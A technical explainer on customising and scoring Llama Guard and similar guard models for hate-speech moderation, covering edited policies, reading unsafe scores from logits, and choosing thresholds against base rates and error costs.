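Deleting hazards is the simplest edit to the list. A developer can also replace the whole list with another organization's, or change what a category covers.

Inan and colleagues replaced Llama Guard's usual category list with OpenAI's and tested the model on OpenAI's dataset. Its AUPRC rose from 0.837 to 0.847, and to 0.872 when they added two to four worked examples for each category. Some of the examples were safe messages that looked unsafe, which may be why they helped more than OpenAI's category descriptions did.

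Inan and colleagues conclude that adapting the model through its prompt is effective, but the gain from new categories is only 0.010. OpenAI's policy and Meta's may overlap so much that the list hardly matters for an overall verdict. Alternatively, the model's verdicts may depend mostly on its training, whatever the list contains. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because few of the messages in it should get a different label when the list changes.

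The more thorough option is to train the model further. Inan and colleagues did this with Llama Guard, using ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. After training on a fifth of the examples, Llama Guard did about as well as the underlying Llama 2 model did after training on all of them. But a platform would have to repeat the training, with labelled examples, whenever its rules changed.

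Willats and colleagues argue for supplying the policy at run time instead of retraining the model. Their system, the Contextual Policy Engine, uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a detailed hate speech policy for passages relevant to a post and gives them to a model based on Llama 3.3, which judges the post against them. Moderators can change the rules by editing the policy, keep different versions for different countries, and see which passage led to each decision. The authors acknowledge that each decision takes more computing, that the search can miss the right passage, and that gaps in the policy leave gaps in enforcement.

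They report an F1 of 0.988 for the system on HateCheck, but their counts of caught and missed hateful posts do not add up to the 2,563 in the test. Bertie Vidgen, one of the paper's four authors, also helped create HateCheck, so the policy and the test may reflect the same view of what hate is.

Their next experiment added three targets that hate speech policies often leave out: Trump voters, furries (people who identify with humanlike animal characters) and homeless people. Each group had 460 posts, 354 of them attacks. They added the groups to their own system's policy but did not change the other systems. Their system's F1 was 0.972, while Llama Guard's fell to 0.597 when any unsafe verdict counted and 0.420 when only the S10 label did.

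That is a poor measure of Llama Guard's flexibility, because its instructions did not cover these groups. S10 does not list political affiliation, hobbies or housing status, and a model that followed the definition literally would have flagged almost none of the attacks. The reported F1 and accuracy figures imply that Llama Guard applied the S10 label to about 12 percent of the attacks on Trump voters, 20 percent of those on furries and 48 percent of those on homeless people. Some of the flags on furries may be correct, since one of the insults in the test contains an anti-gay slur. The figure for homeless people is harder to reconcile with the definition, and suggests that the model treats more speech as hate than the text of S10 covers.

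In its documentation, Meta invites developers to rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions. This contradicts Willats and colleagues, who count Llama Guard among the commercial systems and write that users could extend these systems' protection to new groups only by costly retraining. They did not run the obvious experiment of adding "housing status" to S10 and repeating the test, so their results don't show whether such an edit would have worked.

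In their last experiment, they instead removed one group at a time from their own system's policy. The system then correctly allowed 97 to 99 percent of posts about the exempted group. But exempting furries also reduced the share of attacks on Trump voters that it caught from 94 to 86 percent, and exempting homeless people reduced it to 85 percent. Changing the rule for one group affected another even in a system designed for edits, so a developer should retest the whole policy after each change.

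### Do guard models obey an edited policy?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address this directly, and their results are mostly discouraging for models that learned a single list of hazards.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynaBench, a set of 543 test conversations in which a chatbot either follows or breaks a custom policy. The policies average about 14 rules, such as a ban on giving discounts. To test Llama Guard 3, Hoover and colleagues added a custom category, "Policy Violations", and explained that breaking any of the rules counted as unsafe. Llama Guard 3's F1 was 13.1 percent on DynaBench, compared with an average of 72.1 percent on six ordinary safety tests. Qwen3-8B, a general chat model not trained as a guard, scored 60.7 percent on DynaBench.

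This shows that Llama Guard 3 can't enforce arbitrary rules that a developer adds to its list. It is weaker evidence about changes to the hate category, because a ban on discounts is nothing like the hazards Meta trained the model on, and many of the conversations are long or include attempts to trick the chatbot. Adding "profession" to the characteristics in S10 is a much smaller change.

In a cleaner test, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) in *LPG* took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". The second change in Llama Guard's training does the same thing. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, the guard model that Hoover and colleagues had built for custom policies, did so in only 36 percent, often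 still flagging conversations that no longer broke any rule. Qwen3-4B's result may be inflated, because that model tends to answer "safe" even under the full policy.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which should make no difference, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent. They conclude that its specialised training had weakened an ability that general models keep. Neither test included Llama Guard 3. It might do better on deleted rules because it was trained for that kind of change, but this is a guess.

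Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis. It reports that guard models often learn to match surface features of a message to a fixed label, so putting a new policy in the prompt does not guarantee a new judgment. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) adds that Meta trained and evaluated the Llama Guard models within one policy. That is slightly too strong, given the experiment with OpenAI's categories, but Inan and colleagues did not test which verdicts changed when the same messages were judged under different policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) proposes such a test for images.

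The usual remedy is to train the model on the same content under conflicting policies. SingGuard's training data includes full lists of rules, partial lists, single rules, and rules with new exceptions or a wider scope, with the content relabeled for each version. On a test with changing rules, SingGuard was 74 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for a general model of similar design. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same method to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. It started from Qwen3Guard, whose 4B and 8B models caught only about 2 percent of the violations on DynaBench. After the new training, AdaGuard's 4B model classified 72 percent of the DynaBench conversations correctly, while answering "safe" every time would score about 51 percent.

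The most relevant test for judging hate alone is in *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), and was built for Mistral's guard model. Each question concerns one category, and in half of the test pairs the content is unsafe only under a neighbouring category, so the correct answer is "no". For example, a text about kidnapping is a negative for a question about physical violence. This is one-versus-all scoring with only the hardest negatives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters and reasons before answering, had an F1 of 94.1 percent, and the 3B Shieldstral had 91.3 percent. In an earlier trial, a version of Shieldstral scored 61.1 percent without the specially generated pairs and 84.4 percent with them. A model can therefore learn to judge one category at a time if it gets enough examples of what does not belong in it.

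Calvi and colleagues class Llama Guard 4 as a model whose policy developers are not meant to change at run time, whereas Meta documents Llama Guard 3 as a model whose policy they can change. The details of the 2023 training suggest an answer in between. Inan and colleagues removed whole categories from the list and renumbered the rest, but they do not describe changing the wording under a heading. Cutting the list down to S10 is therefore close to what the model was trained on, and it is reasonable to rely on it after a quick check. Rewriting S10 departs further from the training and needs thorough testing.

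Both checks are easy to run. To test a single-category prompt, a developer can run it on posts that are violent, sexual or criminal but not hateful, and count how many the model labels "unsafe". To test an edited definition, the nurses' forum could collect insults aimed at nurses and ordinary complaints about them, then run each post twice, with and without "profession" in S10. If the edit works, adding "profession" should change most verdicts on the insults from "safe" to "unsafe" and leave verdicts on the complaints the same.

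## How a score is read from the first token

Llama Guard can label two posts "unsafe" after giving that word a probability of 0.51 for one and 0.99 for the other. To tell them apart, a developer has to look at the logits behind the verdict. The calculation is short, but developers can easily apply it to the wrong token, especially with Llama Guard 3 8B.

### From logits to a score

The model reads the whole prompt, from the task line to the output instruction, and gives a logit to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens that could come next. The developer looks up the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", each of which is a single token, and subtracts the second from the first to get the logit margin. The unsafe score follows from the margin:

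unsafe score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the two logits. The formula is softmax applied to two tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, so the score depends only on the difference between their logits. For example, logits of 3 and 1 give the same score as logits of 13 and 11.

| Logit margin | exp(−margin) | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.88 |
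| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 |

Negative margins mirror these values, so a margin of −2 gives 0.12. The score changes quickly around a margin of 0 and hardly at all at the extremes. *Tutorial*, a guide by LuisVasquezBSC on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a score of 0.00004 for a harmless exchange about how to kill a process in Linux, which corresponds to a margin of about −10.

Rounding can erase differences between the highest scores. Meta's example code loads the 8B model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. If the final probabilities stay in that format, any margin above about 6 becomes a score of exactly 1, so posts with margins of 7 and 12 get the same score. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before applying the formula avoids most of these ties.

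Generation settings can also distort the score. Hugging Face's *Support Llama 3.2 conversion (text models)*, a change to its Llama conversion code, sets a default temperature of 0.6. Every logit is then divided by 0.6 before a word is chosen. That would raise a margin of 2 to 3.3 and a score of 0.88 to 0.97, so a developer should read the logits before such settings apply.

Under the same defaults, the model picks each word at random according to its probability, so the written verdict can change from one run to the next. LuisVasquezBSC points out that if "unsafe" has a probability of 60 percent, three runs on the same message would typically give "unsafe" twice and "safe" once. The score calculated from the original logits doesn't depend on that random choice.

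### Raw and renormalised probabilities

In the model card for Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta briefly tells developers to take "the probability for the first token", use it as the probability of the unsafe class, and apply a threshold. Taken literally, this gives the wrong score whenever the model answers "safe". If "safe" has a probability of 0.99, the unsafe score should be about 0.01, not 0.99. An earlier wording, which ctdfuji quotes in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, is slightly clearer because it includes the instruction to "turn that into" an unsafe probability.

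In *classification probability*, Gerald001 asked how to get a probability for each verdict. Meta's Llama organisation on Hugging Face replied with a link to a general guide to the probabilities of generated tokens. LuisVasquezBSC objected that this method gives no probability for "unsafe" when the model writes "safe". Subtracting the probability of "safe" from 1 usually gives a close estimate, but only if the model gives almost no probability to words other than "safe" and "unsafe".

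The model card also leaves open what to do about those other words. The raw probability of "unsafe" comes from a softmax over the whole vocabulary, so every other token takes a share. The renormalised probability divides the raw probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the raw probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe", which gives the same result as the formula above. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, renormalised in this way when they tested nine guard models. These invented cases show when the choice makes a difference:

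| Raw probability of "unsafe" | Raw probability of "safe" | All other tokens | Renormalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.9995 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the second message counts as unsafe only after renormalising. A gap like this could arise if an unfamiliar prompt made the model likely to begin with a token other than "safe" or "unsafe", such as the capitalised "Unsafe". With a normal prompt, the gap should be tiny. In a trace of Llama Guard 2 in ctdfuji's thread, "safe" had a probability of 0.9998 for the Linux exchange, leaving at most 0.0002 for all other tokens.

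The renormalised score is the better default, because a low raw probability can mean either that "safe" was the likely first token or that something else was. The sum of the two raw probabilities is also worth recording. If it is far below 1, as in the third row, the prompt is probably wrong or the developer is reading the wrong position.

### The line break before the verdict

The 8B model writes a blank line before its verdict, so the score has to be read from the second token. LuisVasquezBSC inspected the model's output and found that it began with two line breaks, which the Llama 3 vocabulary treats as a single token. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the verdict appears to come first, because the template ends with the marker that closes the assistant's header and the sample replies begin with "safe" or "unsafe".

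ASTRA-RL, software from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), includes a scorer that is based on Llama Guard 3 8B and relies on the same assumption. According to SISL's *Llamaguard*, the scorer multiplies the probability of the double line break by the probability that "unsafe" comes next, and it gives 0.9947 for a reply that begins to explain how to build a bomb. A product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors, so the line break must have had a probability of at least 0.9947.

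A small difference between prompts probably explains this. In the ordinary Llama 3 chat template, which appears in Hugging Face's code, the prompt includes a double line break after the assistant's header. Meta's documented template for Llama Guard 3 stops at the header, so the model seems to generate the line break itself.

The damage from reading one position too early depends on the method:

- The raw probability of "unsafe" is close to 0 for almost everything. In the bomb example it could be at most 0.0053, so the reply would pass at any ordinary threshold.
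- The probability of whichever token the model generated is close to 1 for almost everything, because that token is the line break. A developer who took the model card literally would flag every message.
- The renormalised score compares two words that the model was not about to write. It may look plausible and even rise for hateful posts, which makes this version of the mistake the hardest to notice.

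LuisVasquezBSC solves this by adding the double line break to the end of the prompt, so that the verdict becomes the next token. The published code turns the prompt into text and then tokenizes it again. This probably starts the prompt with two start-of-text markers, since Meta's template includes one and the Hugging Face tokenizer adds another. It is safer to turn off the tokenizer's automatic marker, or to leave the prompt unchanged and read the second output position.

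Other versions of Llama Guard can behave differently. For example, the Llama Guard 2 trace starts directly with the verdict. Anyone comparing the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3, as Jin, Wanner and Koya did, should therefore print the first few tokens from each model before calculating scores.

Looking up the wrong token also raises no error. The trace in ctdfuji's thread lists "unsafe" as token 39257, but the code in a later reply looks up 39527, with two digits swapped. Anyone who copied that code would get the probability of some other token. LuisVasquezBSC's code avoids this by getting the number from the tokenizer.

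### What the score means

With a prompt that lists only S10, the unsafe score is the probability the model assigns to a hate violation, and with a full-taxonomy prompt it is the probability the model assigns to any violation. The full-taxonomy score should logically be at least as high as the S10 score, because hate counts in both, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this because the two scores come from separate runs.

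The score describes the model's own judgment, which may not match how often the model is right. It can also reflect the user's question rather than the reply being checked. SISL warns that Llama Guard has sometimes flagged harmless replies for this reason. In SISL's examples, a conversation that ends with a refusal to help hack a computer scores 0.0002. That is far too low to flag, but about 14 times the score for a conversation with only a question about the capital of France and its answer.

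Llama Guard was not trained to score severity, although SISL's documentation also tells users that higher scores mean more harmful content. Inan and colleagues labelled each prompt and response as safe or unsafe and gave it a category, but they did not grade its severity. A crude joke about women's driving and a demand to expel an entire ethnic group would have the same target word, "unsafe". The joke could score 0.99 because it is blatant, while the demand could score 0.60 because it is written in polite, bureaucratic language. Severe content may often be easier to recognise, so severity and the score may well be correlated, but a moderator who ranked posts' severity by score would sometimes put them in the wrong order.

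A score of 0.70 also doesn't mean that 70 percent of people would object to the post. A model could learn something like that percentage if many people labelled each message and the training data kept all their votes. A post that seven out of ten people called hateful would then appear as "unsafe" seven times and "safe" three times, and training would push the score towards 0.70. But Inan and colleagues describe a single safe-or-unsafe label for each item, assigned by Meta's red team. Disagreement among the labellers could still affect the score indirectly if they labelled similar posts differently, but it would reflect the views of a small group of specialists, not the public.

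Meta made a pruned version of the 1B model, with fewer layers, and fine-tuned it to match the 8B model's logits (*Llama Guard 3 1B*, 2024). The pruned model therefore learned from how strongly the 8B model favoured "unsafe" as well as from the labels, so a middling score from it may partly reflect the 8B model's uncertainty about similar messages.

### Probabilities of the category codes

After "unsafe", the model writes a line break, the letter "S" and a number, each with its own probability. The model calculates the probability of "10", the number for hate, on the assumption that everything before it, including "unsafe", is already there, so this probability is not by itself a score for hate. In Liu and colleagues' notation, the probability of a category likewise depends on the safe-or-unsafe verdict.

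Suppose a polite post about a mosque has an unsafe score of 0.001. If a developer forced the model to continue from "unsafe" and "S", it might assign "10" a probability of 0.90 as the next token. This would mean that if the post broke a rule, it would probably be the one about hate. The probability of the whole sequence is only 0.001 × 0.90, or 0.0009.

In the Llama Guard 2 trace, the model classifies a reply that tells someone who feels low to go to a bar and get wasted. It assigns probabilities of 0.9747 to "unsafe", 0.9992 to the line break, 1.0000 to "S" and 0.7283 to "2". Their product, about 0.71, is the probability of the complete verdict. The probability that the reply is unsafe is much higher than the probability that "2" is the first category listed.

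SISL's scorer does this multiplication for the category the user selects, including S10. It avoids the mistake in the mosque example, but it measures the probability that S10 is the *first* code, which is a problem for posts that break more than one rule. Take an invented call to shoot every Hindu in town, judged with the full list:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Verdict is "unsafe" | 0.98 |
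| First code is S1 | 0.90 |
| First code is S10 | 0.08 |
| After S1, the model adds a comma and another code | 0.95 |
| That second code is S10 | 0.92 |

The probability that S10 comes first is 0.98 × 0.08, or about 0.08. The probability that it comes second, after S1, is 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92, or about 0.77. The probability that S10 appears in the verdict is therefore about 0.85, but SISL's method would report 0.08. Meta's sample verdict lists its codes in numerical order, and if the model usually does the same, S10 will often come after the codes for crimes.

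Adding up the probabilities of every possible sequence that contains S10 would fix this, but it takes more work than using a prompt that lists only the hate category, which gives a score for hate directly.

### Category scores from other services

Many commercial moderation services return a separate score for each category in one call. Inan and colleagues describe the 2023 version of OpenAI's tool as a classifier that can assign several of eleven labels at once. A post can therefore score high for both hate and violence, whereas in SISL's method the probabilities of the possible first codes add up to 1, so a higher score for one leaves less for the others. To get one overall score from such services, Inan and colleagues took the highest category score, so a post with 0.2 for hate and 0.9 for violence would get 0.9. Llama Guard instead gives one overall score when the prompt contains the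 full taxonomy, and needs a separate run for each category score.

Scores from different systems may differ in meaning even when they share a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues left commercial services out of their tests because those services' scores could not simply be interpreted as probabilities. A developer who moves from one of these services to Llama Guard therefore can't assume the old threshold will work.

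### Tools that discard the score

Some software built around Llama Guard never shows the score. Mozilla's any-guardrail, a common interface to different guard models, supports the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, it lists any category codes and marks a message as invalid if the generated text contains "unsafe". It also returns the raw text, but always leaves the score field empty. In *Integrating Llama Guardrails for Content Safety with Llama Stack*, a guide to Meta's Llama Stack toolkit, the request "How to make a bomb?" produces the code S9 and a refusal, but no score.

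Searching for "unsafe" anywhere in the model's output works whether or not a line break comes first. But it reduces scores of 0.51 and 0.99 to the same answer, so the operator can't make the filter stricter or more lenient by moving a threshold. Anyone who needs the score has to run the model directly or use a hosting service that returns the probabilities of both "safe" and "unsafe".

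## What a fixed threshold does

A threshold turns each unsafe score into a decision, and researchers often set it at 0.5. Jin, Wanner and Koya used that value for hate speech. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares a new guard model with Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and five other families, calls 0.5 the standard choice. Meta tells developers to apply a threshold but does not recommend a value.

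### The threshold as a margin

The unsafe score depends only on the logit margin, so every threshold on the score corresponds to a threshold on the margin. For a margin m and a threshold t, the system flags a message when:

1 / (1 + exp(−m)) > t

exp(−m) < (1 − t) / t

m > ln(t / (1 − t))

| Threshold on the score | Threshold on the margin | Probability of "unsafe" divided by that of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
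| 0.10 | −2.20 | 1/9 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 999 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags a message whenever "unsafe" has a higher logit than "safe". With a standard prompt, no other token comes close, so the flag normally matches the written verdict if the model always outputs its most likely token. The flag and the verdict can differ if a third token, such as the capitalised "Unsafe", has the highest logit, or if the software picks tokens at random.

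A threshold of 0.5 is also unusually robust to mistakes in the code. If a developer reads the logits after the software has divided them by a temperature of 0.6, every margin grows but none changes sign, so a threshold of 0.5 still flags the same messages. A threshold of 0.90, however, would flag every message with an original score above about 0.79. At the top of the range, 16-bit rounding can give all the highest scores the same value, so a very high threshold is better set on the margin than on the score.

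### Costs of the two errors

Flagging a harmless post and missing a hateful one do different kinds of damage. If a platform can estimate, even roughly, how harmful each mistake is, it can calculate the best threshold from those estimates, as long as the score is calibrated (for example, 30 percent of posts with a score of 0.30 are hateful).

Let p be the score, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the post is harmless with probability 1 − p. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when:

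p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the operator of a homework chatbot for children considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. The chatbot's threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10. The operator of a religious debate site considers a false alarm, which would wrongly remove a post, four times as bad as a miss, so the site's threshold should be 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. The first operator should flag a post with a score of 0.30, and the second should leave it up.

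Only the ratio F / M matters, and on the margin scale the threshold is ln(F / M). A threshold of 0.5 is the best choice when the two errors are equally bad, but few operators would say that they are.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the platform does with a flagged post. Deleting a harmless post can silence someone, while sending it to a moderator takes a minute of the moderator's time. A platform could therefore use two thresholds, say 0.20 for review and 0.90 for automatic removal.

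*PGuard*, a paper from Alibaba, tested a similar arrangement with a second AI model in place of the moderator. The guard checked everything, and the second model reviewed only what the guard flagged. On replies to prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety training, precision rose from 95 to 100 percent while recall stayed at 86 percent. Recall could not rise because the second model never saw the harmful replies the guard missed. The first stage of such a system should therefore have as low a threshold as the cost of reviewing allows.

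### Rare violations

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. The table takes Llama Guard 3 8B's recall (0.931) and false positive rate (0.040) from Meta's test and applies them to 100,000 messages.

| Share that violate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46,550 | 2,000 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 9,310 | 3,600 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 931 | 3,960 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 93 | 3,996 | 0.02 |

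The model is equally good in every row, but when violations are rare, it has far more harmless messages to get wrong. Both rates cover all hazards together, according to the table caption in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, so they only illustrate the point for hate speech. Meta's card also does not give the threshold used to produce them.

Whether a precision as low as 0.19 is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. For the children's chatbot, a miss does as much harm as 9 false alarms, so the 931 correct flags prevent as much harm as 8,379 false alarms would do. The filter produces only 3,960, so it is worth having. For the debate site, a wrongful removal does as much harm as 4 misses, so the 3,960 wrongful removals do as much harm as 15,840 misses, and the filter prevents only 931. The site would be better off with no filter than with this one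 at this threshold.

Raising the threshold would help the debate site by reducing false positives, but it would also lower recall. Even if recall stayed at 0.931, the false positive rate would have to fall from 4 percent to about 0.9 percent for half the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be correct.

Rarity also affects the cost rule, because a score can be calibrated on one set of messages and badly wrong on another. Suppose the scores are calibrated on a test where 43 percent of messages are unsafe, roughly the share in Meta's test, and a platform then uses them on posts of which 1 percent are. If the harmful and harmless messages otherwise look alike in both places, Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is to subtract the difference in log odds from every margin:

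ln(0.43 / 0.57) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.3

To flag only posts that are more likely than not to violate, the platform would need a threshold of 4.3 on the original margin, or about 0.987 on the original score. For its own model, *Safety Reconstructed* calls a cut-off of zero the "equal-prior threshold". Zero is the natural cut-off if harmful and harmless messages are equally common, which is far from true on most platforms.

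The false positive rate also varies with the messages being checked, so a developer can't simply copy it from a model card. *PGuard* reports how often guard models flagged user messages in two collections that it treats as harmless. Qwen3Guard's 8B model flagged 0.4 percent of the messages in Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chatbots, and 13 percent in WildChat, a set of real conversations. Some of the WildChat messages may well deserve a flag, but a thirtyfold difference is a good reason to measure the rate on the platform's own messages.

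### Choosing a threshold from labelled posts

An operator who can't say how harmful each kind of error is can label a sample of posts and see which ones each threshold would flag. Inan and colleagues recommend AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, partly for this purpose, although only the curve itself helps an operator compare thresholds.

Inan and colleagues also chose a threshold for a competitor, Microsoft's Azure service, which rated content from 0 to 6. They tried each cut-off from 1 to 6 and kept the one with the highest average precision on the dataset. This favored Azure, because choosing a threshold on the test data tends to make a system look better than it would on new data.

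*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which looks for formal guarantees about guard models, uses two other rules. One picks the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is recall plus the share of harmless items that the model lets through, minus 1. The other, which the paper calls pessimistic, sets the threshold at the lowest score among the known harmful items, so the model misses none of them.

Both rules have hidden assumptions. The Youden index gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false positive rate, however few harmful items there are. If 1 percent of posts are hateful, one point of the false positive rate covers 99 times as many posts as one point of recall. Maximising the index then treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which is more extreme than in the children's chatbot example. The pessimistic rule depends on a single item.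 One harmless post mislabelled as hateful, with a score of 0.0004, would lower the threshold to 0.0004. The rule's guarantee also covers only the labelled items, so a new hateful post can still score below the threshold.

When hateful posts are rare, the operator has to label many posts to measure recall reliably. If 1 percent of posts were hateful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten hateful ones, and each would change the measured recall by ten percentage points. The operator can add hateful posts from elsewhere to measure recall, but should measure the false positive rate on ordinary posts and combine both figures with the platform's real rate of hateful posts.

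### Different thresholds for different categories

A single threshold may not suit every hazard. Failing to flag instructions for making a nerve agent is worse than failing to flag a libel, and some hazards are more common than others. The model may also recognise some hazards better than others. In tests by Inan and colleagues, the first Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.927 on prompts about criminal planning and 0.798 on prompts about guns and illegal weapons. Prompts about guns were much rarer in the data, which tends to lower AUPRC, but prompts about controlled substances were also fairly rare and the model scored 0.944 on them, so rarity alone may not explain the lower score on guns.

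To give hate its own threshold in Llama Guard, an operator needs a single-category prompt.

The guard in *PGuard* has a built-in threshold for each category. It reads a chat model's internal activity while the model runs and estimates probabilities for 29 categories of harm in nine groups. It flags a message when the probability of any harmful category reaches that category's threshold. Alibaba's researchers calibrated the thresholds on validation data held out from training, separately for each version of the guard, for user messages and replies, and for text with and without images. The paper does not specify which measure the calibration was meant to maximise.

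Its "Hate Speech" group contains four categories. These are the thresholds for one version, which uses running averages of the activity in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model:

| | Abusive curses | Defamation | Threats and intimidation | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User message, text only | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Reply, text only | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| User message, with image | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
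| Reply, with image | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Very few of these values are close to 0.5. The threshold for threats is 0.10 for a user's message and 0.90 for a reply, although the category and the underlying model are the same.

Some of this variation is probably noise. Across the 12 versions of the guard, the threshold for threats in text replies ranges from 0.13 to 0.90, which suggests that the validation data did not determine it precisely. The thresholds for threats in users' text messages are more consistent, with all 12 between 0.10 and 0.18. In all 12 versions, the threshold for abusive curses is higher for users' messages than for replies, perhaps because people swear harmlessly more often than chatbots do. No threshold in the paper is below 0.10, so that may have been the lowest value the researchers tried, and the best value for some categories could be lower.

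These numbers would not transfer to Llama Guard. The "Hate Speech" group covers insults and threats against anyone, while much of what S10 covers is classified elsewhere, with prejudice under social ethics and incitement against religious or ethnic groups under extremism. The probabilities also come from a different kind of classifier, in which raising the probability of one category in a group lowers the probabilities of the others. A message that is both abusive and threatening could therefore get a modest probability for each, which might explain some of the low thresholds.

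The paper doesn't test how much the separate thresholds help. Its guard had an average F1 of 0.836 on users' text messages, compared with 0.814 for Qwen3Guard's generative 8B model, but it used calibrated thresholds while most of the rival systems ran at their default settings. With 29 categories and four kinds of input, each version that handles images needs 116 thresholds, and each threshold needs enough labelled examples to be reliable. Someone who uses Llama Guard only for hate may still need different thresholds for users' posts and chatbot replies, even with the same definition of hate.

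### Qwen3Guard's middle level

Qwen3Guard has another way to handle borderline content, a third label called "controversial". The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "unsafe" content as harmful in most scenarios, and "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. Hate speech shares a category, "Unethical Acts", with insults, defamation and some kinds of misinformation.

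The controversial labels came from disagreements between models, not between people. The Qwen team had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made a model more permissive about borderline cases. They split their data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item as controversial if the two models disagreed. The report is inconsistent about which mixture produced the stricter model, but it was probably the one with extra unsafe examples. The team later used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct errors in the labels.

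This is close to having two thresholds. Changing the mix of training examples should shift a model's margins the same way the correction for rarity does, so the controversial items are roughly those that fall between a low threshold and a high one. The Qwen team fixed both thresholds during training, and the operator can only choose between them.

That choice has a large effect on some tests. These are F1 scores for the 8B model on English prompts:

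| Dataset | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation data | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard's test set | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Neither mode scores better on every dataset, which is good evidence that datasets differ in how strictly they label. The report's headline average of 90.0, over these five datasets and two easier ones, uses the better mode for each. Using one mode throughout would lower the average to 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. An operator would have to label some messages first to find out which mode works better.

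The Qwen3Guard report argues that guard models with two labels struggle to adapt to datasets with different standards. This is true of Llama Guard's written verdict, but much less so of its score, because an operator can move the threshold to any value. The report compares Qwen3Guard's better mode with a single result for Llama Guard 3 8B, which averaged 79.4. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a better threshold would close. Qwen3Guard's middle label has the advantage of working when a hosting service returns only text.

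Software can make the label look like a score. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard* describes a tool that converts the three labels to 0, 0.5 and 1. The 0.5 stands for the controversial label and is not a probability. A threshold of 0.5 could mean either mode, because a rule that flags scores of at least 0.5 catches controversial messages and one that flags only scores above 0.5 lets them through.

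### Changing the prompt under a constant threshold

Rewording the prompt can make a carefully chosen threshold unsuitable. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four models from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. All eight are general-purpose chat models, not guard models.

Debevc and colleagues mainly studied political bias, but in one experiment they asked models to detect hate speech. They used 13,320 English texts, with 666 hateful and 666 non-hateful texts for each of ten target groups. Each prompt contained a text and a target group, and asked whether the text was hate speech against that group. They applied softmax to only the logits of the permitted answers, much as one does with "safe" and "unsafe", and called the result P(Hate). For each model, with and without an assigned political persona,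 they sampled 300 prompt configurations that varied the instruction, the introductory context, the wording of any persona and the target group.

The average P(Hate) over the whole test set varied between configurations, even though the texts stayed the same. Across different wordings of the instruction, the average had a standard deviation of 0.22 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, and 0.06 to 0.10 for the other seven. Personas and introductory context had effects of 0.02 to 0.14.

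Shifts of that size can change decisions when the cut-off is fixed at 0.5. For example, a post could score 0.45 with one instruction and 0.55 with another that means the same thing. Debevc and colleagues report how much the average probability changed, but not how many decisions flipped. That number could be small if most posts score near 0 or 1, but it could be large even where the average barely moves, if some scores rise while others fall.

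They also found that 0.5 means different things for different models. Their threshold-free measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For texts about LGBTQ+ people, without a persona, two models were almost equal:

| | AUC | Recall at 0.5 | Precision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
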